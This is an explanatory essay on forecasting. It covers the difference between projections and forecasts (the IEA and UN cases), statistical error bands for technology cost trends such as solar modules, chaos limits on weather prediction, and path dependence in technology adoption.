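The argument fails when the publisher has another reason for the choice. Malthus described what would happen if the population kept doubling every 25 years, as it then did in America, to urge people to have fewer children. He hoped to help prevent the doubling from continuing and was not forecasting that it would. Climate scientists study pathways with very high emissions partly to see how the climate responds, whether or not they think such emissions are likely.

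An agency may also have less admirable reasons for choosing an assumption it has little reason to believe. In 1982, the US Census Bureau assumed net immigration of 450,000 a year, which implicitly put illegal immigration at zero. Keyfitz presumed that the Bureau did not want to accuse the Department of Justice of tolerating large-scale lawbreaking. If so, Dorn's inference was wrong in this case, because the Bureau had little reason to believe its own assumption. But that hardly helps the Bureau, since users who trusted its judgment would have received a figure chosen to avoid giving offense instead of a best estimate.

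Official demographers described their projections as the arithmetical consequences of their assumptions, but Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, pointed out that readers could not repeat the arithmetic. Some publications did not state the assumptions, others gave them only in general terms, and none included the data needed to reproduce the results. Because readers could not check whether the results followed from the assumptions, Keyfitz treated the published projections as forecasts, and had already compared 1,000 of them with the populations that followed.

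A publisher can fairly say that its projection was not a forecast if it stated its assumptions completely enough for others to repeat the calculation, and gave a reason for choosing them other than that they seemed likely. Ahlburg and Lutz want demographers to say "forecast" wherever there is any predictive intent, even implicit, which still leaves "projection" for cases where there is none.

### The IEA's reply to its critics

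The International Energy Agency has used the same defence for its solar figures, which were far too low for years. Its critic Auke Hoekstra paraphrased that defence for an opinion article in pv magazine USA. In his version, the IEA says that the *World Energy Outlook* is not a forecast, that its scenario assumes governments keep current policies and add no new ones, and that it is not the agency's problem if everybody uses it as a forecast. The IEA would probably put this less bluntly, but its disclaimer in the 2025 edition matches the first point. The agency wrote that there is "no single storyline about the future of energy" and that a set of scenarios lets readers explore where different choices lead.

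The latest edition came out in November 2026. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, it keeps the net-zero pathway, which would limit warming to 1.5°C in 2100, and the two exploratory scenarios of the year before. The exploratory ones differ in the policies they include:

- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already put into law or into force. Evans points out that this amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon their plans for new ones.
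- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that are firmly developed but not yet in force. It includes a government's pledge only if firm policy backs it.

The edition also has a new case about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, where war with Iran has curbed shipping. In it, countries respond to the shock by doing more for their energy security, which could cut oil demand by over 4% by 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. The main scenarios changed little from the previous year, even though the IEA calls the crisis the largest energy shock in history. This is less odd for scenarios than it would be for forecasts, because the scenarios respond mainly to policies that governments have adopted or firmly developed.

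The argument from selection applied when the New Policies Scenario was the IEA's main scenario. It applies less clearly now that the IEA publishes two exploratory scenarios and presents neither as more likely. The choice of scenarios is still not neutral. The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and revived it in 2025 after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025). The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, then wrote that in this scenario the IEA "expects" oil demand to reach 113 million barrels a day by 2050.

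Saying that the scenarios are not forecasts excuses only part of the error, even if it is true. The scenarios assume that policies stay the same, so new policies excuse a miss only to the extent that they caused it. Hoekstra argues that the figures remain very wrong even after allowing for policy changes. Policy could explain the whole gap only if governments had added a large batch of unplanned subsidies every year.

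### Testing the "if" and the "then" separately

Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, argues that modelers should check their results whatever label they give them. Suppose a modeler assumes that oil will cost more than a certain price, and it ends up costing less. The published statement then doesn't apply to what happened, and some would call it a projection and leave it unchecked. But because the result depends on the oil price, the same model can also produce a result for cheap oil. Briggs wants the modeler to compute that result after the fact and compare it with the outcome.

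The miss then divides into two parts. Let M(a) be the model's result with the assumed inputs, M(b) its result with the inputs that actually occurred, and y the outcome:

y − M(a) = [M(b) − M(a)] + [y − M(b)]

The first bracket is the input error and the second is the model error. In an invented example, a simple model adds 2 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels for every $1 billion of yearly subsidy. Its makers assume that governments will spend $20 billion, but they spend $30 billion:

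| | Yearly subsidy | Panels added |
|---|---|---|
| Published projection | $20 billion | 40 GW |
| Rerun with the actual subsidy | $30 billion | 60 GW |
| Outcome | $30 billion | 100 GW |

The projection was 60 GW too low. Rerunning the model with corrected inputs removes 20 GW of that error, so the assumption of no new subsidies explains a third of it. The remaining 40 GW is due to the model itself.

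A rerun can also show that a projection was accurate only by luck. If the outcome had been 40 GW, the projection would have matched it, but the rerun would still have given 60 GW. The model would have been 20 GW too high, and an equal and opposite error from the assumed subsidy would have hidden this.

How the miss divides between the inputs and the model depends on what counts as an input. Suppose the modelers had also entered a panel price that turned out too high, and a rerun with the actual subsidy and price gives 90 GW. If the price counts as an input, the inputs explain 50 GW of the miss and the model only 10 GW. But if the publisher told readers only that the projection assumed current policies, the price was a claim by the publisher rather than a stated condition, and the subsidy change still excuses only 20 GW of the miss.

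The IEA's solar projections started from investment costs that were too high, and a promise to hold policy constant does not excuse a wrong starting cost. Only rerunning the model could show how much of the total error came from policy, costs or the model's structure, and Hoekstra complained that outsiders could not see how the model worked.

Forecasts, projections and scenarios are not equivalent, although Briggs concludes that they are. Briggs also concludes that all three carry the same burden of verification, which is right when there is a model to rerun. If a projection assumed expensive oil, rerunning its model with the actual oil price tests the model but not whether the assumption was sensible. A forecaster is responsible for both. A scenario that is only a story has no model to rerun.

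Climate scientists routinely do something close to what Briggs asks. *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2022) describes hindcasts in which modelers give the climate model the greenhouse gases and aerosols that the atmosphere actually received. This removes the emissions assumption as a source of error, so comparing the results with observed climate tests the model's physics.

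Unlike a climate forecast, a projection does not start from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere, so it can't be expected to produce an El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, in the right year. A fair test therefore compares long averages, in which natural swings are small next to the effect of greenhouse gases. Risbey and colleagues also caution that success over past decades may not carry over to a much warmer climate, and that the record contains few independent tests.

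### Where population projections go wrong

In a population projection, getting from the assumptions to the result is mostly bookkeeping. The demographer takes the number of people of each age, adds births and immigrants, subtracts deaths and emigrants, and repeats. With the right starting population and rates, the total could hardly be wrong. Demographers can therefore say that a projection is correct unless the arithmetic is wrong, but this offers little reassurance because it doesn't cover errors in the inputs, where nearly all the problems can arise.

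*The Accuracy of Past Projections*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion*, shows how large those errors have been. It compares UN and World Bank projections with later estimates for the same countries. Five years ahead, the average error for a country was just under 5%. It grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years, to 17% at 30 years. The figures for 10 and 20 years below apply that rate:

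| Years ahead | Average error for a country | Share of variation in errors due to the starting population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 5% | at least 60% |
| 10 | about 7% | about 40% |
| 20 | about 12% | about 20% |
| 30 | 17% | about 10% |

Over short horizons, population projections were wrong mainly because forecasters didn't know the exact starting population. Their starting figures were off by about 3% on average, and the UN revised its estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times between 1951 and 1996. Over long horizons, the assumed rates of fertility, mortality and migration mattered more. Errors in fertility accounted for three to four times as much of the variation as errors in mortality, and errors in migration accounted for at least as much as errors in fertility. Forecasters predicted the direction of net migration correctly in only 60% of cases.

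Projections of world population were much more accurate than those for individual countries, because countries that came out too high partly offset those that came out too low. In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, 3.6% above the 6.06 billion it estimated shortly before that date. For projections twenty years ahead, the average error was 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with over 100 million. Forecasts made in the late 1960s had about two-thirds of the error of those made in the late 1950s, but forecasts made since the 1970s have improved little when compared over the same number of years ahead.

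### Why high and low variants are not probability ranges

Many agencies publish a high and a low variant around the medium one. Ahlburg and Lutz note that users treat these as confidence intervals although demographers tell them not to. They sympathize with the users, since the high and low figures seem meant to show the highest and lowest numbers that are reasonably possible. But the agencies don't give the probability that the outcome will fall between the two variants. Keyfitz wrote that a user gains little from the variants without knowing whether that probability is 50% or 99.9%.

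A user cannot work out the probability from the variants either. The UN's standard high and low variants differ from the medium only in assuming that women have, on average, half a child more or fewer. All three start from the same population, so they show no range in the first year, when actual errors already averaged about 3%. They also contain the same number of people aged 80 and over for the next 80 years, since those people have already been born. This leaves anyone planning old-age care with no range, yet UN projections for Europe and Northern America have underestimated the number of people over 80 by 12% only 15 years ahead.

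Adding up countries causes the opposite problem, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose ten countries of equal size have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10%, and a demographer sets each country's high variant 10% above the medium. Each country has a 16% chance of exceeding its high variant. The total has a standard deviation of only 3.2%, so the chance that it exceeds the sum of the high variants is less than one in a thousand. The actual chance would be higher, because real errors are not independent. A change in family size, for example, can spread across borders. Even so, the range between the low and high variants can be too wide for the world when it is too narrow for a single country.

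### How the UN came to publish probabilities

According to Ahlburg and Lutz, by the late 1990s users were increasingly asking forecasters to state how uncertain their figures were. The UN's Population Division moved toward doing so in stages, and for its 2010 revision it adopted a statistical model of fertility developed with academic statisticians. The model estimates how quickly each country's fertility falls and how much it fluctuates, based on that country's history and the experience of all the others. A computer then draws thousands of possible paths, and the median path became the basis of the medium variant.

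The researchers then did the same for life expectancy and ran the usual population calculation on every simulated pair of paths. This gives thousands of possible populations for each future year, and the middle 80% form an 80% range. In 2014 a team led by the UN demographer Patrick Gerland put the world population in 2100 between 9.6 and 12.3 billion with 80% probability. The high and low variants from the same set of UN projections were 16.6 and 6.8 billion, a range more than three times as wide. The population would reach one of those figures only if, for the rest of the century, women in every country kept having half a child more than expected, or half a child fewer.

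The 2014 ranges did not include uncertainty about migration. This omission hardly affects the range for the world total, but it makes the ranges for many individual countries too narrow, because forecasters have predicted migration badly.

Since 2015 the UN has published probability ranges with its regular revisions, alongside the old variants. These ranges are forecasts, so later counts can test them. If far fewer than 80% of countries end up inside their 80% ranges over many revisions, the UN will not be able to defend the ranges as projections that only work out the consequences of some assumptions.

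## How a cost trend becomes a forecast with error bands

The UN's demographers derived their probability ranges by measuring how irregularly fertility had changed in the past and assuming it would change just as irregularly in the future. Farmer and Lafond do much the same for the costs of technologies. They add a random term to the generalized Moore's law, calculate how fast forecast errors should grow, and check whether past errors grew that fast.

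### A trend with shocks that accumulate

Costs never fall by exactly the same percentage every year, so a forecaster has to decide what a departure from the trend means. Suppose a silicon shortage leaves solar modules 15% dearer than the trend. The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost, and it treats such a departure as temporary, with next year's cost expected back on the line. Farmer and Lafond treat the new cost as the new starting point. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, then

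y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost, and n(t) is a random shock drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's yearly volatility. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift. Each shock has a permanent effect, so costs can leave the old trend line and never return to it. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the random walk forecasts better on average than the fitted line, especially a few years ahead.

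To make a forecast, the analyst takes the last m yearly changes in log cost and uses their average to estimate the drift μ and their spread to estimate K. The costs between the first and last year cancel out of the average, so an unusual first or last year gives a poor estimate of the drift even if every other year was typical. The central forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. Converted back into dollars, this forecast is the median, so the cost is as likely to end up above it as below.

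### How large the errors should be

The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and because they are independent, their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate repeats itself every year, so after τ years its contribution to the variance is τ²K²/m. A further correction is necessary because K too is only an estimate. Measured in units of K², the expected squared error is

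(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket represents future random shocks, whose uncertainty no amount of past data can reduce. The τ²/m represents uncertainty about the true trend. It starts small but grows faster, and the two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. The first factor accounts for the uncertainty from estimating the volatility. It is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 when m is 33.

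With five yearly changes as data, the typical forecast error is about 1.5 times the yearly volatility one year ahead and 14 times twenty years ahead. With 33 changes, the twenty-year figure drops to about 6. Volatility is the only property of the particular technology that appears in the formula, which does not include μ. Errors for transistors and beer should therefore follow the same distribution once each is divided by that technology's volatility. This allowed Farmer and Lafond to pool errors across technologies. They had to, because many of their series were only 15 or 20 years long and no single series was enough for a test.

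Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have more volatile costs, so a steep trend doesn't guarantee a narrow error band. The cost of sequencing DNA had a drift of −0.84 a year and a volatility of 0.83, while the cost of milk had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02.

### The test on past costs

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 cost series, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 in which the cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each series, they started at the earliest year with five yearly changes behind it and forecast the cost in every later year in the data, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years.

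The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but they were too large throughout. With independent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each shock carry over partly into the following year:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

The shocks v are independent, and θ determines how much of last year's shock carries over into this year. If θ is positive, an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Some of this correlation may come from recording costs as yearly averages, since the yearly averages of a random walk have correlated changes even when the walk's own steps are uncorrelated.

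With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons, and the pooled errors followed the predicted bell curve closely enough to pass a statistical test. The match in size is weak evidence for the model, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. Better evidence is that one value worked for twenty horizons and also gave roughly the right shape of distribution. But when they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was about 0.25, and with that value the distribution of errors failed the test. So 0.63 seems to be partly a correction for things the model leaves out. Farmer and Lafond doubt that one value can be right for every technology.

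The number of hindcasts also makes the test look stronger than it is, because a forecast from 1990 for 2000 and one from 1991 for 2001 share most of their years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated data sets with the same lengths and overlaps, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. Removing half the technologies at random made little difference. Longer records reduced the errors by about as much as expected if the trends were stable. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some sign of overestimating progress, though few of the series were long enough to test this well.

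### Solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the log cost of solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Over seventeen years, that drift lowers log cost by 1.7, which takes the median from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to $0.15 in 2030, the same as the plain trend projection.

The width of the error band depends on τ + τ²/m, which is 17 + 8.8 = 25.8. If shocks are independent, the standard deviation of log cost in 2030 is 0.15 × √25.8, or 0.76. If successive shocks are correlated, with θ = 0.63, it rises to 1.03. For the price not to fall, log cost must end up 1.7 above the median, which is 2.2 standard deviations with independent shocks and 1.65 with correlated ones.

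| θ | 95% range for 2030 | Chance of no fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent shocks) | 3 to 67 cents | 1% to 2% |
| 0.25 (estimated from the cost series) | 2.5 to 90 cents | 3% |
| 0.63 (matched to the hindcast errors) | 2 cents to $1.13 | 5% |

Farmer and Lafond's published 5% chance that the cost will not fall comes from the last row. It is more than three times the chance the simple model gives. All three rows have the same trend, volatility and median, so the whole difference comes from accounting for how wrong earlier forecasts had been.

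The range from 2 cents to $1.13 is wide, but the middle half of the outcomes falls between about 7 and 30 cents. Forecasters can also use the method to estimate how likely solar is to undercut a rival, which they can't do from a single figure. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and has no cost trend. Solar's median cost falls below the competitor's after 11 years. How likely solar is to be cheaper in any other year depends on how volatile both costs are.

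Actual prices have fallen faster than the median forecast. In November 2025, Chinese modules sold for 8.8 cents per watt before shipping and import duties (pv magazine, *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease*, 2025). Inflation since 2013 has been roughly a third, so this is about 6.5 cents in the forecast's 2013 dollars. For 2025, the same calculation gives a median of 25 cents and about a 5% chance of a price that low. By January 2026, the price was back up to 11.5 cents after news that China would remove a tax rebate on exports (pv magazine, *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December*, 2026). That was still well inside the band, at around the tenth percentile.

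How accurate the forecast looks depends just as much on the choice of market. Buyers in the United States, who face tariffs, paid about 33 cents for delivered modules in December 2025, according to S&P Global. Adjusted for inflation, that is almost exactly the forecast's median. Farmer and Lafond's series is an average of selling prices, so neither market is quite the right comparison.

### Wright's law and why it gives similar answers

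Wright's law, cost = bx^(−w), ties cost to cumulative production x instead of to the date. In terms of yearly changes, with shocks added, it becomes

change in log cost = −w × change in log x + shock

For solar modules w is about 0.38, and 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, so each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 23%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the Farmer and Lafond test for Wright's law on 51 of the same 53 technologies. They dropped DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it, and electric ranges because production had not grown.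 They derived a matching error formula and ran hindcasts, each from six years of data.

The hindcasts for Wright's law used actual later production, while those for Moore's law used only the date. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

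Wright's law and Moore's law agree because cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. If the log of cumulative production rises by a constant r each year, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a drift of −wr, where w is the Wright's law exponent. Lafond and colleagues measured the two separately for solar and got 0.38 for w and 0.32 for r. Their product, 0.1209, almost equals the yearly decline in log cost measured directly, 0.1213.

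In practice r is nearly constant even when production fluctuates, because cumulative production is a sum over all past years and one bad year barely affects it. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation for this smoothing. If production grows 10% a year with a volatility of 10%, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%. For most products, then, Wright's law adds little to Moore's law, because cumulative production is close to a straight line in time on a log scale.

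This also makes w hard to estimate. An analyst could estimate it precisely if production had changed erratically and cost had followed, but production grew steadily. For milk, cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year, while the measure of performance that stands in for cost improved by 2% a year. The estimated w is 2.6. If production caused the improvement, doubling all the milk ever produced would cut the cost by five-sixths. A doubling takes a century at that pace, and the more natural explanation is that dairy farming improved for other reasons.

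Whether production itself lowers costs matters when someone wants to change production. If making more modules makes them cheaper, a subsidy buys future savings, but if costs fall with time anyway, it would be better to wait. Lafond and colleagues stress that the link between production and cost is well established as a correlation but not as a causal effect. Cheaper products also sell more, so part of the correlation comes from lower costs increasing production.

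### Forecasts that depend on how much people build

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) chose Wright's law because they wanted forecasts that respond to effort. Their cost forecasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen) are conditional, because each assumes a given path of deployment.

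In tests on past data, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the method's 95% bands. Electrolyzers had a short, erratic cost record, so their forecasts were poorer and their bands were appropriately very wide.

Way and colleagues compare this record with that of the large energy-economy models used in climate policy. Nine modeling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline cuts the cost by about a quarter, while a 15% decline cuts it by four-fifths. Modelers had built minimum solar costs into many of the models, and actual costs fell below several of these minimums.

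The comparison isn't quite even, because Way and colleagues used actual deployment in their hindcasts, while the other models had to estimate it and came out too low. Part of the 2,905 errors therefore comes from the deployment estimates rather than from the link between deployment and cost. But in 2010 Farmer and a colleague published a forecast for 2020 using a simple version of Wright's law, and according to Way and colleagues it was far closer than any of the model projections.

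Way and colleagues defined three future deployment paths. Fossil fuels disappear from the energy system by around 2050 in the Fast Transition and by around 2070 in the Slow Transition, and they continue to dominate in No Transition. All three paths provide the same energy services. Way and colleagues used a different statistical model for oil, coal and gas because those prices have no long-run trend. They then simulated thousands of possible future cost trajectories and calculated the total cost of each path to 2070.

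The Fast Transition was cheaper than No Transition in roughly 80% of cases, whether future costs were discounted lightly or heavily. The expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%. A slower transition saved less because the world would keep buying fuel for longer.

The 80% is the estimated chance that the first path would cost less than the third, assuming that Wright's law is causal enough to hold when the world builds that quickly. Way and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of the paths is, including the fast transition. Some of their simplifications favor fossil fuels, as they point out, but it is harder to tell which way others bias the comparison. For example, their model keeps the world on its path even when solar turns out expensive, though in reality people would switch to something cheaper.

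### Models against experts

The usual alternative to a statistical model is expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for a cost and a range. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies for which they had expert forecasts and actual costs. They made model forecasts from various past years, using one kind of model driven by time and another driven by deployment, and checked both the expert and model forecasts against 2019 costs.

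The models did better than the experts. Their 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one of the research institutes involved. The experts' ranges were too narrow, and they are also generally narrower than the models' in the 2030 forecasts that Meng and colleagues added, so the experts may be overconfident again.

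Both the models and the experts were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and markets drove a structural change across the energy sector. If so, the five misses share one cause and are not independent evidence. They also don't justify making every forecast slightly more optimistic, because Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts at long horizons were biased towards optimism.

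The study covers few technologies and horizons of at most ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in general. Way, whose own work relies on one of the methods, is a coauthor. The result is still hard to dismiss for mature products with good price records, but it doesn't apply to products that nobody has sold yet, for which experts may be the only source.

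### What the bands leave out

Farmer and Lafond tested their method only on technologies that had improved, and they judged improvement from the whole of each series, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster in the middle of such a series could not have applied this filter. The 13 technologies they dropped included crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies show no long-run fall in cost. Someone who sees a few years of falling prices for a new product does not know whether the fall will last, so the error band should be wider than the formula gives, mainly on the expensive side.

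About three-quarters of the sample's 53 series are chemicals and metals, and many of these come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They end just before the 1973 oil embargo, which raised the price of the raw material for much of the chemical industry. A method based on past errors accounts for structural breaks only as often as they occur in its sample, and a large part of this sample ends too early to include this one.

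Coal power shows how long a trend can last before it reverses. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) traced American costs back to 1882. They found that plant construction costs fell from 1902 until 1970 and then rose, which they attribute partly to pollution controls. Farmer and Lafond date the reversal a decade later. The share of the coal's energy that plants converted into electricity rose from under 3% to about a third by 1960 and has stayed there since. An analyst in 1970 would have had almost seventy years of data on construction costs. With so large an m, the error formula would have included almost no uncertainty about the trend, even though it was about to reverse.

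A trend can also break toward faster improvement. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching payloads into orbit, reports a statistical test that suggests costs began to fall faster around 2010. Its central projection for payload growth uses only data from the years since then, and the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. A forecaster who does not believe in the break would use a longer record and project a higher cost for 2040.

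A forecaster using Wright's law must also choose what counts as production. Suppose manufacturers have built one gigawatt of each of two electrolyzer designs, costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and they then build another gigawatt of the first design. If only experience with the first design lowers its cost, that experience has doubled and the cost falls 20%. If experience with either design counts, the total has grown from two gigawatts to three and the cost falls 12%. *The structure of technological learning* finds differences of this kind in actual electrolyzer forecasts and recommends examining the model's structure as closely as the learning rate. The error bands do not include this uncertainty, because an analyst calculates them after choosing a structure.

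Analysts can't estimate drift or volatility for a technology with no price history, but they can borrow both from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customized, which they can do more reliably than guess a future cost. Analysts then look up how quickly costs fell for other technologies of that type. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped 83% to 100% with the real ones. All three technologies succeeded, so the selection problem applies to this test too.

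Finally, use has to be forecast separately from cost. Even if solar modules became nearly free, land, wiring, permits and storage would still cost money. Farmer and Lafond put no error bands on their projection of solar energy's growth, and noted that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. Estimating where adoption will level off is another problem. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and builds a probabilistic method to replace them.

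## Why complex systems are hard to forecast

Farmer and Lafond could forecast the cost of solar modules from past changes alone, without any theory of how modules improve. The past is a poorer guide to many other questions about technology and society, for several reasons that call for different remedies. For example, better measurements let meteorologists forecast the weather further ahead, but they don't help anyone foresee a scientific discovery.

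### Small errors that grow

In the early 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was running weather simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, he typed in numbers from a printout that had shortened .506127 to .506. The resulting forecast was very different from the one made with all six digits.

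Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same sensitivity in just three equations for a fluid heated from below, with no random part at all. The simulated fluid keeps reversing its direction of circulation at irregular intervals. One variable reaches a peak on each circuit, and the height of each peak almost completely determines the next. Lorenz simplified this relation to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1:

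next M = 2M if M is below ½, and 2 − 2M if M is above ½

Both halves of the rule double any small difference. The two numbers from the printout soon part ways under it:

| Steps | Full number | Rounded number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.506127 | 0.506000 | 0.000127 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.274 | 0.144 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 0.192 | 0.848 | 0.66 |

A starting error ε grows to 2^k × ε after k steps, as long as it stays small. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches 0.1, it lasts log₂(0.1/ε) steps, or 9.6 for the rounding error here. A starting value ten times as precise gives 12.9 steps, and one a hundred times as precise gives 16.3. Each tenfold gain in precision adds about 3.3 steps, because log₂(10) is about 3.3.

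Lorenz could not yet say whether the limit for the atmosphere was "a few days or a few centuries". By 1972 he had estimated that errors in forecasts of large storm systems double about every three days (Palmer, 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). At that rate, measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by ten days.

The actual gain is probably about half that. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the useful range of forecasts at around 10 days and estimate that a tenfold cut in starting errors would extend it by up to 5 days. In one test they changed the starting state of a leading weather model by a tenth of the present uncertainty. Fifteen days into the forecast, the altered run had extreme cold over most of the United States and slightly mild weather in northern Europe. In reality, northern Europe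 was very cold and most of the United States was close to normal.

Precision buys less than the simple rule suggests because errors in single clouds double faster than errors in storms, and errors in the eddies inside clouds double faster still. Palmer gives an idealized calculation. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts last 7 days. Halving the boxes brings in smaller motions, whose errors grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total can never exceed

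7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Lorenz proposed such a fixed limit in 1969. This is a much stronger claim than the one in his 1963 paper, whose equations allow forecasts any distance ahead if the starting conditions are known precisely enough. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved whether the full equations of fluid motion have such a limit, but simulations suggest that they do. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* finds that perfect starting conditions would extend useful forecasts by 4 to 5 days, and that nearly all of this gain comes from removing the first 90% of the error in those conditions.

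AI forecasts have kept some skill for more than 30 days, which seems to contradict the two-week limit, but their starting states were calculated from the weather that followed. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took the known weather of 2020 and worked backwards to the starting states from which an AI weather model, GraphCast, would best reproduce it. These states cut GraphCast's average ten-day error by 86%. When a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, started from the same states, its error fell by 21% at most, so part of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. Palmer also describes a test in which Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. A forecaster doesn't have the later weather to work from, and Vonich and Hakim leave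 open whether anyone can find such starting states in real time.

Chaos limits forecasts of details much more than forecasts of averages. Brayshaw (2018), in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, shows this by adding a small constant push to Lorenz's three equations. The path from any one starting point is as hard to predict as before, but over a long run the share of time the system spends in each state changes predictably. Greenhouse gases are such a push on the climate. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day in 2060, but climate scientists can work out how average temperature responds to a given path of emissions.

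### Small events that decide the winner

In path dependence, an outcome depends on the order of earlier events. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) introduces the idea with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no law sets which side of the road to use. Driving on either side becomes more attractive as more people do it, so once one side is far enough ahead, everyone joins it. A forecaster could safely predict that all the drivers will end up on the same side, but not which side, because a small event on the first day, such as a dog running into the road, might decide it.

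Economists call this feedback increasing returns. Many technologies have it, because they improve with use or because users benefit from having the same equipment as others. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version of Arthur's model in which half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. A buyer gets 10 units of benefit from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of the one chosen. At first everybody buys their favorite, and the lead moves up or down by one with each purchase. But once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its lead adds more than 2 units of benefit, so even people who prefer B choose A from then on. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead. On average, one of the two takes over the market after about 440 purchases. Someone who knows every preference and every benefit in advance, but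 not the order in which buyers arrive, can do no better than give each technology a 50% chance.

With diminishing returns, the same buyers produce a predictable result. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. Such technologies become less attractive as more people adopt them, so leads tend to shrink and market shares settle near values that an analyst can calculate from costs and preferences.

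A simple urn experiment shows how chance can have permanent effects. *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) starts from a scheme that George Pólya and a colleague published in 1923. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. The first addition moves the share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth can move it by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The share therefore always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. After 100 draws, the urn is as likely to have gained 100 red balls as 50.

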